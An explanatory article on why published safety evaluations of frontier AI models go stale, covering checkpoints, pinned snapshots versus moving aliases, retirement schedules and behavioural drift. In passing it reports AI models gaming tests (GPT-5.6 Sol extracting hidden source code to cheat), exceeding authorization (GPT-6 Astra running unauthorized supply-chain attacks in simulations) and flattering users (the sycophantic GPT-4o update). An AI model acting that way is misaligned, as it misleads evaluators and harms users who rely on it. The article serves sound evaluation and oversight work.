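# Frontier Model Release Cadence and the Shelf Life of Safety Evaluations

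## Which model was tested, and how a result goes out of date

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these tests themselves and publish the results, usually in documents called system cards or model cards. Outside organizations, including the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), test many of the same models. Each result comes from testing one version of a model at one time with one set of methods, but developers keep updating their models, releasing new ones and withdrawing old ones. Anyone relying on a published result therefore has to check whether it still applies to the model now in use.

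On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published an assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) and to a "railfree" version, which, judging by the name, ran without the usual safeguards. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the level OpenAI labels Critical for AI self-improvement. Suppose a firm's security officer finds this assessment at the end of August. The firm's programmers use GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the rest of the staff use it in ChatGPT.

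The programmers using Codex and their colleagues using ChatGPT have different models. On August 6, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and left the earlier version in Codex. Both versions have the same name, but *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, distinguishes them by month, July and August. METR's work in June could only have covered a model that existed then, so it applies much more directly to the version in Codex than to the one in ChatGPT.

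### From checkpoint to retirement

Developers save many slightly different versions of a model, called checkpoints, during the main training run and the further training that makes the model useful in conversation and teaches it to refuse some requests. They test several of these checkpoints, so some scores in a system card come from versions that customers never use. For the August update, OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints" and said it had introduced no new training designed to advance cyber ability between those checkpoints and the launch models. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), Anthropic evaluated the final version of Claude Opus 4.7, but for some dangerous abilities it reported the highest score across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report danger, but those scores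 do not describe the released model alone.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires developers to specify which tested version was identical to the deployed one, or say that none was. If none was, they must estimate the difference in ability. If they tested other versions, they must also state which of those had the full set of safeguards.

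Internal use comes next, or overlaps with the end of training. The developer's staff use the model before customers can, and OpenAI's system cards now cover this stage in a separate section, as in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Tests that wait for release miss anything that goes wrong during this stage. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) see a particular problem with a model that might act against its developers' wishes, because training it and using it inside the company could cause harm before anyone had finished evaluating it.

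Outside testing usually happens around this time too, and the testers depend on the developer for the model they test. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an API and relied on OpenAI's label to identify the checkpoint. Its confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve the text before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of that review.

Release is the date on which a developer makes a new model version available to the public or to paying customers. A limited preview can come earlier, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated June 26, announced a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. The model's release date is July 9, when it became available to customers in general. METR published its assessment on the day of the preview, thirteen days before release.

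A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that a customer can request by its exact name, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An alias, such as `gpt-5`, is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. Readers need the snapshot's name to know which version a test result describes. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 used labels that matched no dated snapshot, so an auditor could not tell which snapshot had produced the published safety scores.

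Developers update models after release, sometimes within weeks. The comparison tables in OpenAI's August card have separate columns for GPT-5.5 Instant, its May update and its June update, so one product name covers three versions. OpenAI updated the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports new safety results dated October 7, about two weeks after OpenAI released those models.

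A model is superseded when its developer releases a newer one in the same line. OpenAI superseded GPT-5.6 Sol on September 22 with the release described in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. The older model may keep working long afterwards. It is retired when the provider stops serving it and requests to it fail.

Developers do most of their published testing just before release, when the system card has to be ready. AISI also tests before release, and tests again afterwards to see how models perform in real use and to have a baseline for newer ones. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also lists reasons to test that are unrelated to a release date, including a significant change to the system, such as a new tool or a longer memory for text, and a discovery by outsiders, such as a new way to get around safeguards. In a recent example of testing after release, AISI published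 an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on September 28, more than three weeks after the model came out. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through the software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What the tests measure, and what a safety case adds

Tests of dangerous ability are meant to measure how much a model could contribute to serious harm. For instance, testers check whether it can find the mistake in a virology protocol or break into a simulated company network. They use sets of questions, long tasks with tools, experts who probe the model by hand, and experiments that compare people working with and without it. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training.

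Tests of behavior measure what a model does when it has a choice. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Whether a model can cheat like this and whether it tends to are separate findings, and a model can be very able and well behaved, or the reverse.

Safeguard tests examine a model's protections against misuse. Some are trained into the model, which learns to refuse certain requests. Others surround it, such as classifiers, separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested the August version against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a model's refusals) using the model alone, without the full set of production safeguards, and noted that this measures one layer of protection.

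One document can treat these questions very differently. This is how OpenAI dealt with them for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Question | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Does it produce forbidden content? | Tested the updated model at its lowest reasoning setting, without the surrounding safeguards |
| Can it help someone create a biological threat? | Tested the updated model at maximum reasoning effort; left out one of three tests for the Critical level, because the other two had already decided the outcome |
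| Can it carry out cyberattacks? | Tested near-final checkpoints |
| Can it speed up AI research? | Ran no tests, and relied on the model's similarity to the July version |
| Does it refuse dangerous requests about biology and hacking? | Tested the updated model |
| Do the classifiers and monitors around it hold? | Kept the safeguards of the July version and referred readers to the earlier system card |

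So there is no single answer to whether OpenAI tested the August model. Each line needs its own.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as these results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also relies on premises, and Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, doubt two that such cases often use. The first is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. However, a model that fails a task may only have lacked the right prompt or tool, so test results set a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. The second is that evaluators will see weaker, precursor abilities before the dangerous ones arrive, but nothing guarantees that order.

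For a model already in service, the argument needs some further premises that often go unstated. Written out, a simple safety case against misuse might run like this:

1. The model that customers use is the one that the testers had, or differs from it in no way that matters.
2. The testers brought out about as much ability as a determined attacker could.
3. In those tests the model stayed below the level at which it could do serious harm.
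4. Where it did not, the safeguards are in place and hold.
5. So the model is safe enough for this use.

METR could not establish the third premise by its own measurement. Its estimate of the length of software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete varied enormously depending on whether cheating counted as failure or success, and METR considered none of the resulting figures robust. It based its conclusion instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of others. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the state of the field in June.

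One case can also depend on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports many kinds of tests on the new model. But part of its verdict on biological weapons rests on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment it refers to an August report. If someone found a serious fault in the older work, the newer conclusions would lose some support.

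### Three ways a result goes out of date

**The model in service has changed.** This makes the first premise false, and it happened to the firm's ChatGPT users. New weights are the obvious cause, but Abraham and Bucknall also count differences between the chatbot and the API, and changes to the system around the model, such as its standing instructions, its classifiers or the routing that decides which model answers. Any of these can make a published result inaccurate for people using the product, even if the weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update when the provider doesn't disclose it. OpenAI's August update was not silent, since the company published new results for it.

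The remedy is to establish which version is in service and then either test it or explain why its differences from the evaluated version do not matter. Outsiders can do only part of this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an outside party verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. The firm's programmers presumably have the model METR tested, but they too have to take OpenAI's word for it.

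**The model is the same, but the world or the test method has changed.** Here the second or fourth premise fails. Barnett and Thiergart give the case of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited hardly any buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. A project named Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software around a model that supplies tools and organizes its work), and the model exploited most of them at the first attempt. The earlier score had measured the model together with a weak set of tools, so anyone who read it as a limit on the model was wrong from the start. Safeguards can fail just as suddenly when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

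OpenAI also warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. A difference between an old score and a new one may therefore reflect a change in grading. The remedy is to run the new method on the old model, which is possible only if someone still serves that model.

**A newer model has replaced the tested one.** The old result may still be accurate, and all its premises may still hold, but it concerns a different model from the one people are moving to. The newer model needs its own assessment, or a good argument for carrying the old conclusion over.

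An old result remains relevant, though, while customers still use the model that was tested. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and superseded it with GPT-5.1 that November, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives GPT-5 a shutdown date of December 11, 2026. Customers can therefore use the superseded model for thirteen months, and the tests of GPT-5 are still the relevant ones for them. Similarly, three newer Sol models had followed GPT-5.6 Sol by late November 2026, but endoflife.date, a site that tracks when products lose support, still listed it as active with no retirement date.

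In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by late November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A firm that had spent the autumn checking GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether its results applied to GPT-6.1 Sol. Once GPT-5 is shut down, only OpenAI and perhaps a few customers will be able to test it with better methods. Those customers would need dedicated capacity, which OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for to keep a retired model running.

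## Pinned snapshots, moving names and retirement dates

The first step in identifying which model an old result describes is to check the exact name the evaluator put in the request. Product names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" are too imprecise, since OpenAI used that one for two versions at once. The API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, has more precise names. A customer who wants the model to stay the same can "pin" it by requesting a name that the provider doesn't move to another model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have different conventions for pinning, and names that look alike can work differently.

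### Names that stay and names that move

OpenAI has often given a model two API names, such as the dated snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and the alias `gpt-5`. In principle, the alias could move to a newer model after the snapshot shuts down. In *Clarification needed*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked what `gpt-5-mini` would point to after its dated snapshot shut down. OpenAI now lists the two names together with one shutdown date, so requests to either will fail after that date. For newer models such as `gpt-6.1-sol`, the list gives only an undated name, and the name alone doesn't show whether the version behind it is fixed.

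Anthropic used dated names up to the Claude 4.5 generation, along with shorter aliases, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, that point to the most recent dated snapshot. It dropped the date from Claude 4.6 onward. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each newer name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, identifies a single snapshot, and any updated version gets a new name. The same document notes that many people mistake the newer names for pointers to the latest version.

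Google uses four kinds of model name: stable, preview, latest and experimental. A "latest" name moves with every new release of that type of model. A stable name points to one specific model, and Google says only that such models "usually don't change". Its example of a stable name is `gemini-3.5-flash`, but on October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Although Google announced the switch in its release notes, a program that had pinned either name now reaches a different model without a change to its code.

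| Name | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | One snapshot |
| `gpt-5` | An alias |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | An alias for the newest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One snapshot |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` on the Gemini API | Gemini 3.7 Flash until October 8, 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash since |
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` on the Gemini API | Gemini 3 Pro Preview until March 9, 2026, and then Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
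| `gemini-flash-latest` | Whichever Flash model Google has most recently assigned to it |
| "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT | Whichever version OpenAI is serving in the app that day |

Chat apps are the hardest case because users can't request a snapshot, even if they can choose a model from a menu, and the provider may not announce an update. 9to5Google (2025) noticed that the Gemini app did not signal the change when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. A model can also leave the app's menu while it remains available through the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on February 13, 2026, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), while API customers kept it.

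An evaluator who tested a moving name can often still work out which model it pointed to if the test date is known. Suppose an evaluator tested `gemini-flash-latest` in March 2026. Google's release notes show that the name switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on January 21 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, so the March test used Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A result dated only "May 2026" could belong to either model.

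The notes may also be the only warning of a switch. Google used to promise two weeks' notice by email before it moved a "latest" name. In July 2026 it clarified that this applies to breaking changes, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation. A new model that behaves differently but doesn't break anyone's code may therefore arrive without an email.

### What an evaluator has to write down

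A later reader can identify the tested system if the evaluator records:

- the exact identifier in the request, and the one in the response if there is one;
- the date of each test run, since the publication date may be weeks later;
- the company that served the model, and the platform and region;
- the full system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that come before the user's message;
- the reasoning setting, even when the evaluator left it at the default;
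- any other settings, with the version of the API;
- the tools the model could use, and any limits on them;
- which safeguards were on.

Prompts and grading rules belong in the evaluator's own files. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its stored, reusable prompts and its Evals platform, where customers kept and ran tests. It made the platform read-only before that date.

Providers can also remove settings. Evaluators have often set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero so that repeated tests give similar results. Anthropic removed this parameter and two related ones in the API version of October 21, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google deprecated the same three in July. An evaluator who repeats an older test may now have to accept the provider's own sampling, and the scores may then vary more, or differently, from run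 to run.

Tools matter most for agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. In September, Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version that edits files by replacing lines instead of rewriting them whole, and searches with a dedicated tool instead of shell commands. Changes like these could alter a hacking or software engineering score even if the underlying model were the same.

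Finally, the company that served the model may be a reseller. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, a customer of Vercel, which sells access to other companies' models, complained that Vercel's `gemini-3-pro` performed like Gemini 3.1 Pro in benchmarks. The customer acknowledged that the benchmarks might be wrong, and the case is unresolved. The customer had no better evidence than the model's behavior, and an evaluator who buys access through a reseller is in the same position.

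### What a pinned name leaves open

A pin fixes a model's weights as long as the provider doesn't reassign the name, but the software around them can still change. Anthropic says the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each word from the model's predictions) can all change while the name and weights stay the same. It describes the effects as occasional and minor, and says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

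Anthropic staff took a less cautious position in 2024. When users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, that the model file never changes and that the company saw nowhere drift could happen. The file may well have been identical, but users get the output of the whole service, and Anthropic now acknowledges that the rest of it can change.

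This gap is serious for tests of safeguards because the classifiers are part of what the test measures. A provider could replace them the day after the test without changing the model name. Some providers use separate names for versions with different protections. Google offers `gemini-4-neon-cyber-permissive` to approved customers for defensive security work, alongside the ordinary `gemini-4-neon`, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A refusal rate measured on one shouldn't be quoted for the other. OpenAI's `daybreak-blue-latest` combines an access tier with a moving name. It gives approved defenders access to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

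Default settings can also differ from those used in a published test. Gemini 4 Neon has four reasoning levels and uses the second highest by default, so a test at the highest level may overstate what most customers get, and a test at the lowest may understate it. Claude Fable 5.2's adaptive thinking is always on, so an evaluator can't switch reasoning off to match an old test.

A model's name and retirement date can also depend on the cloud platform. Many companies reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where the names vary. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is `claude-opus-4-6` on Anthropic's API and `anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1` on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* (2025) states that snapshots with the same date are identical on all platforms, but Amazon decides how long to serve them on Bedrock.

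Two teams could send the same model name to Google on the same day and, it seems, test different models if one used the Gemini API and the other used Google Cloud. On November 16, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began redirecting `gemini-3.7-flash` and `gemini-3.5-flash`, Google Cloud still listed both among the models customers could run on its business platform.

### How much notice customers get

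OpenAI classifies models as active, deprecated (still available, with a shutdown date) or shut down. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. Preview models may get only about two weeks' notice.

Anthropic classes its models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. A legacy model gets no more updates, and Anthropic currently lists none. A deprecated model still works, but has a replacement and usually a retirement date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. For each active model, it publishes a date before which it won't retire the model, generally a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is November 9, 2027.

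Google's naming rules set a two-week minimum for preview models and include no figure for stable ones. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is public, and closes the model to new users a month before it retires.

The notice that companies actually gave in 2026 varied widely:

| Model and service | Notice | End of service | Days between | Requests after that |
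|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI API | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 | Fail |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI API | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 182 | Fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude API | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude API | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 | Fail |
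| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini API | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini API | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 14 | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini API | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 0 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The November and December entries for Google come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements. Google may have emailed customers about Gemini 3.7 Flash before October 8, but the deprecation first appears in its release notes that day. OpenAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 half of its six-month minimum notice and doesn't explain why in its list.

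Service lives differ even more. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 as its most capable model and will have served it for 63 days when the redirection starts. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted 56 days, while GPT-5 will have been available for 491. A two-month evaluation can therefore be useful for more than a year at one company but arrive too late at another.

The last column of the table matters for anyone repeating a test. If requests fail, the evaluator learns at once that the model is gone, but if the provider redirects them, the test may produce scores for the wrong model.

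Published retirement dates can also change. In April, Google Cloud listed October 16, 2026, as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, according to Tech Dev Notes, Google removed the shutdown dates for the 2.5 models from the Gemini API documentation. In September, Google described those models as "not deprecated" but limited them to customers who had used them before. Six weeks later, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro. By contrast, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of an image model by more than five months.

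The same model can have different retirement dates on different services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer pointed out that the Gemini API listed no shutdown date for that model, while Google Cloud's page gave October 20, 2026. Microsoft sets its own retirement terms for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. It keeps a generally available version for at least 12 months, and existing customers may use it for six more. It may also upgrade a customer's deployment automatically, as it planned to do with some GPT-4o deployments from March 9, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker.

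### Claude Opus 4 from release to retirement

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under the API name `claude-opus-4-20250514`. The date in the name is that of the snapshot, so counting from that date would overstate the model's service life by eight days.

On April 14, 2026, 327 days after Claude Opus 4 became available, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on June 15. That was 62 days' notice, two more than the minimum, and the model was in service for 389 days in all. An earlier version of Anthropic's list had promised not to retire it before May 14, 2026. Anthropic retired its successor, Claude Opus 4.1, on August 5, the exact date listed for it. These dates are therefore best read as the earliest a model might be retired. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date, October 15, without a retirement notice, and because Anthropic must give 60 days' notice, it should remain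 available until at least early February 2027.

Sixty-two days gives customers little time to test a replacement. Anthropic now recommends Claude Opus 4.8 for users of Opus 4, but probably released it only on May 28, judging by its earliest possible retirement date. If so, customers who wanted to move directly to Opus 4.8 had 18 days to test it. They could have moved to an earlier model in April, but would then have had to test again.

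The June 15 retirement date for Opus 4 applied only to the platforms that Anthropic runs itself. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version on Google Cloud have their own schedules, so it may still be possible to repeat a test of the model there.

### What happens to the evidence

If the evaluator tested Opus 4 correctly in 2025, the score still describes Opus 4 after its retirement. But nobody outside the company can repeat the test to find a mistake, or try a new jailbreak to see whether the model's safeguards were weaker than they looked. Outsiders also can't run a newer test on it to compare it with its successors. Anthropic lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement.

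If an evaluator saved every answer, others can regrade them with a better method years after the model is retired, but they cannot ask the model new questions. The notice period before retirement is therefore a good time to run any missing baseline tests and save the complete output.

New evaluators may lose the chance to test a model earlier than existing customers do. After Google restricted access in September, a team that had not used Gemini 2.5 Pro before could not start testing it on the Gemini API, although existing customers had more than two months left.

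Anthropic retires models because it needs the computing capacity for new ones. It has committed to preserving their weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but has set no date. Preserving the weights keeps retesting possible, though outside evaluators cannot test a model until someone runs it. Repeating a safeguard test faithfully would also require the old classifiers and system prompts.

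Another remedy is to keep a retired model running for a few users. OpenAI sometimes provides dedicated capacity, which could serve evaluators as well as businesses, but it handles requests through its sales team and does not promise that a particular model will be available. An evaluator who signs a contract for continued access before the shutdown date is in a much better position than one who asks afterwards. Even then, the developer controls the model, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer's word that it is the same one.

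Testing an open-weight model does not depend on the developer continuing to host it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Google does with its Gemma models, anyone can keep a copy and test it for as long as they have the hardware. The developer can take down its own hosted version but cannot recall the copies, even if testers later find that the model is dangerous. An evaluator still has to save the exact files and the software that ran them, because a hosting company may serve the same weights with different settings.

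## Changes in models served under the same name

Drift is a change in the behavior of a model that a provider serves under an unchanged name. An evaluator who sends the same request to the same model name a month later can get a different kind of answer. Pinning a snapshot rules out only one cause of drift, a switch to another version, and people who use aliases or chat apps don't have a pinned snapshot. Outside researchers have measured drift several times since 2023, and providers have explained some cases after users complained.

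### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Later studies often cite the paper as a starting point, usually for its result on prime numbers. Chen et al. asked each version whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime, and told it to think step by step. GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

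GPT-4's apparent collapse in arithmetic seems to reflect a change in how it answered. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, and always answering "composite" would score 50% on this set. (The paper gives 99.7%, but its two component shares, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.) The June version had also stopped showing its work, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction to think step by step had raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but it made no difference in June because the model did not follow it.

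So GPT-4's behavior had certainly changed, but its ability may not have. Chen and colleagues did not establish how well the June version would do with a different prompt that got it to write out the steps. The paper acknowledges that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had reported similar findings about the models' one-sided answers.

This distinction determines how much the drift matters for an old safety result. A tester measuring dangerous ability would try other prompts and might recover most of the March performance, so a drop like this one is poor evidence that a model has become less dangerous. In a test of behavior, such as how often a model refuses, the change itself is the finding. By June, GPT-4 was also less willing to answer sensitive questions than it had been in March, so its March refusal rate was out of date.

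The study compared two snapshots that customers could tell apart, so only people using ChatGPT or an alias would have seen the model change under the same name.

### An alias that reversed in two months

The name `gpt-5-chat-latest` was an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot then in use in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the behavior of the model served under that name in mid-August and early October 2025.

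The study used 14 opening messages from people who seemed manic, believed in conspiracy theories or had pseudo-scientific ideas to discuss. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns per conversation, with instructions to be trusting and easily led. Graders marked each reply for four helpful behaviors (pushing back, calming things down, changing the subject to something safer, and suggesting outside help) and four harmful ones (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion, and harmful advice). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

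The August conversations came from SpiralBench, a benchmark whose creator, Sam Paech, is a coauthor of the study. The team ran the October conversations itself with the same 14 openings. GPT-5 graded both sets. The August version showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, helpful behavior exceeded harmful behavior by a factor of the same order of magnitude. GPT-4o, tested through a similar alias, serves as a control. Its results stayed about the same, and a difference in how the two teams ran the conversations would probably have shifted them too.

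The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Kirgis and colleagues also had two people grade the October conversations, and by their scores helpful behavior was only about 2.6 times as strong as harmful behavior. There were just 14 conversations at each date. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that benchmarking for safety is "practically for naught" because the deployed model can differ from the tested one the next day. That goes further than their evidence, because OpenAI had said that the model under this name would change with ChatGPT, and the researchers did not repeat the test on the dated GPT-5 snapshot. But anyone who quoted the August result in October would have reported the opposite of the model's current behavior.

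The same study found that GPT-4o's harmful behavior scored much higher through the API than in the ChatGPT app at the same time (12.7 against 7.4 per turn), although OpenAI offered the API alias for evaluating the chat model. Testing an alias may therefore not show what ChatGPT users get, even on the day of the test.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

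OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

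OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch the update, which it later described as the wrong call. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so the tests the update passed gave no evidence about whether it was sycophantic.

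The model served as GPT-4o in ChatGPT changed several times within a week. OpenAI began rolling out an update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm from the update. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT that weekend would have tested a version that was no longer in use a few days later.

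Users had little chance of knowing this in advance. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it did not proactively announce this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle updates, test for sycophancy before launch, and treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch. In line with the first promise, it announced the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol and included new safety results.

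### Faults in the service around a model

Drift can also happen without further training. Anthropic runs the same Claude models on three kinds of hardware, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own software. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in this infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. The table describes them, as reported by InfoQ (2025), along with three later faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

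| When | What it affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, worst on August 31 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Requests went to the wrong servers, 16% of them in the worst hour |
| August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (until August 28) and Sonnet 4 | A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips corrupted the output |
| Almost two weeks in the same period | Claude Haiku 3.5 | A compiler bug disrupted the step that narrows down candidates for the next word |
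| From March 4, 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort |
| March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning |
| April 16 to 20, 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | An instruction to be less wordy made the model worse at coding |

In 2025, customers got worse answers from Anthropic's models even though the weights had not changed. Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure bugs alone and said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed the incident as resolved on September 17.

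According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the 2026 faults were in the product and did not affect the weights or the API. A safety result from the API would have remained valid for API customers that spring, but developers using the same model in Claude Code were getting different behavior. Willison (2026) highlighted the March 26 bug. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful and repetitive.

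Anthropic had trouble detecting both sets of faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, it admitted that the 2025 problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. In 2026 it began investigating complaints in early March, but acknowledged that at first it could hardly distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback and that its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Each fault affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described different symptoms. An outside evaluator sending a few hundred requests a month would have had much more trouble noticing the faults.

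### Changes behind a chat window

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, independent researcher Oleg Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imaginary reforms. Vasilyev tested each configuration through its chat app twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The scores were fairly stable overall, but Vasilyev found three changes in the services behind them.

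Mistral's chatbot changed most. On September 27, its incognito mode was renamed, and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared, both signs that Mistral had moved the account to a new version of its product. The chatbot's answers then changed all at once and stayed that way for the rest of the month. Its comments explaining its scores for presidential actions averaged 90 characters instead of 31, its confidence ratings for those scores fell from about 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, and the scores became milder.

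Claude Sonnet 5's behavior changed for a few days at a time. Every day, Vasilyev asked the model when its training data ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were also about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms less important. What a model says about itself is unreliable, but the date it gave changed on the same days as its comments and ratings, so Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

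There was no such clue for Claude Opus 5. On five days between September 15 and 21, it became noticeably more neutral and less confident, with many more scores of zero. The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause.

If a provider can change a chatbot's caution about politics for a week without any trace in the interface, the chatbot's refusals could change the same way, though judgments of presidents aren't a safety test. Vasilyev's summary of earlier work suggests such changes are fairly common. Cen and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season and found both slow drift and sudden jumps, only some of which coincided with known updates.

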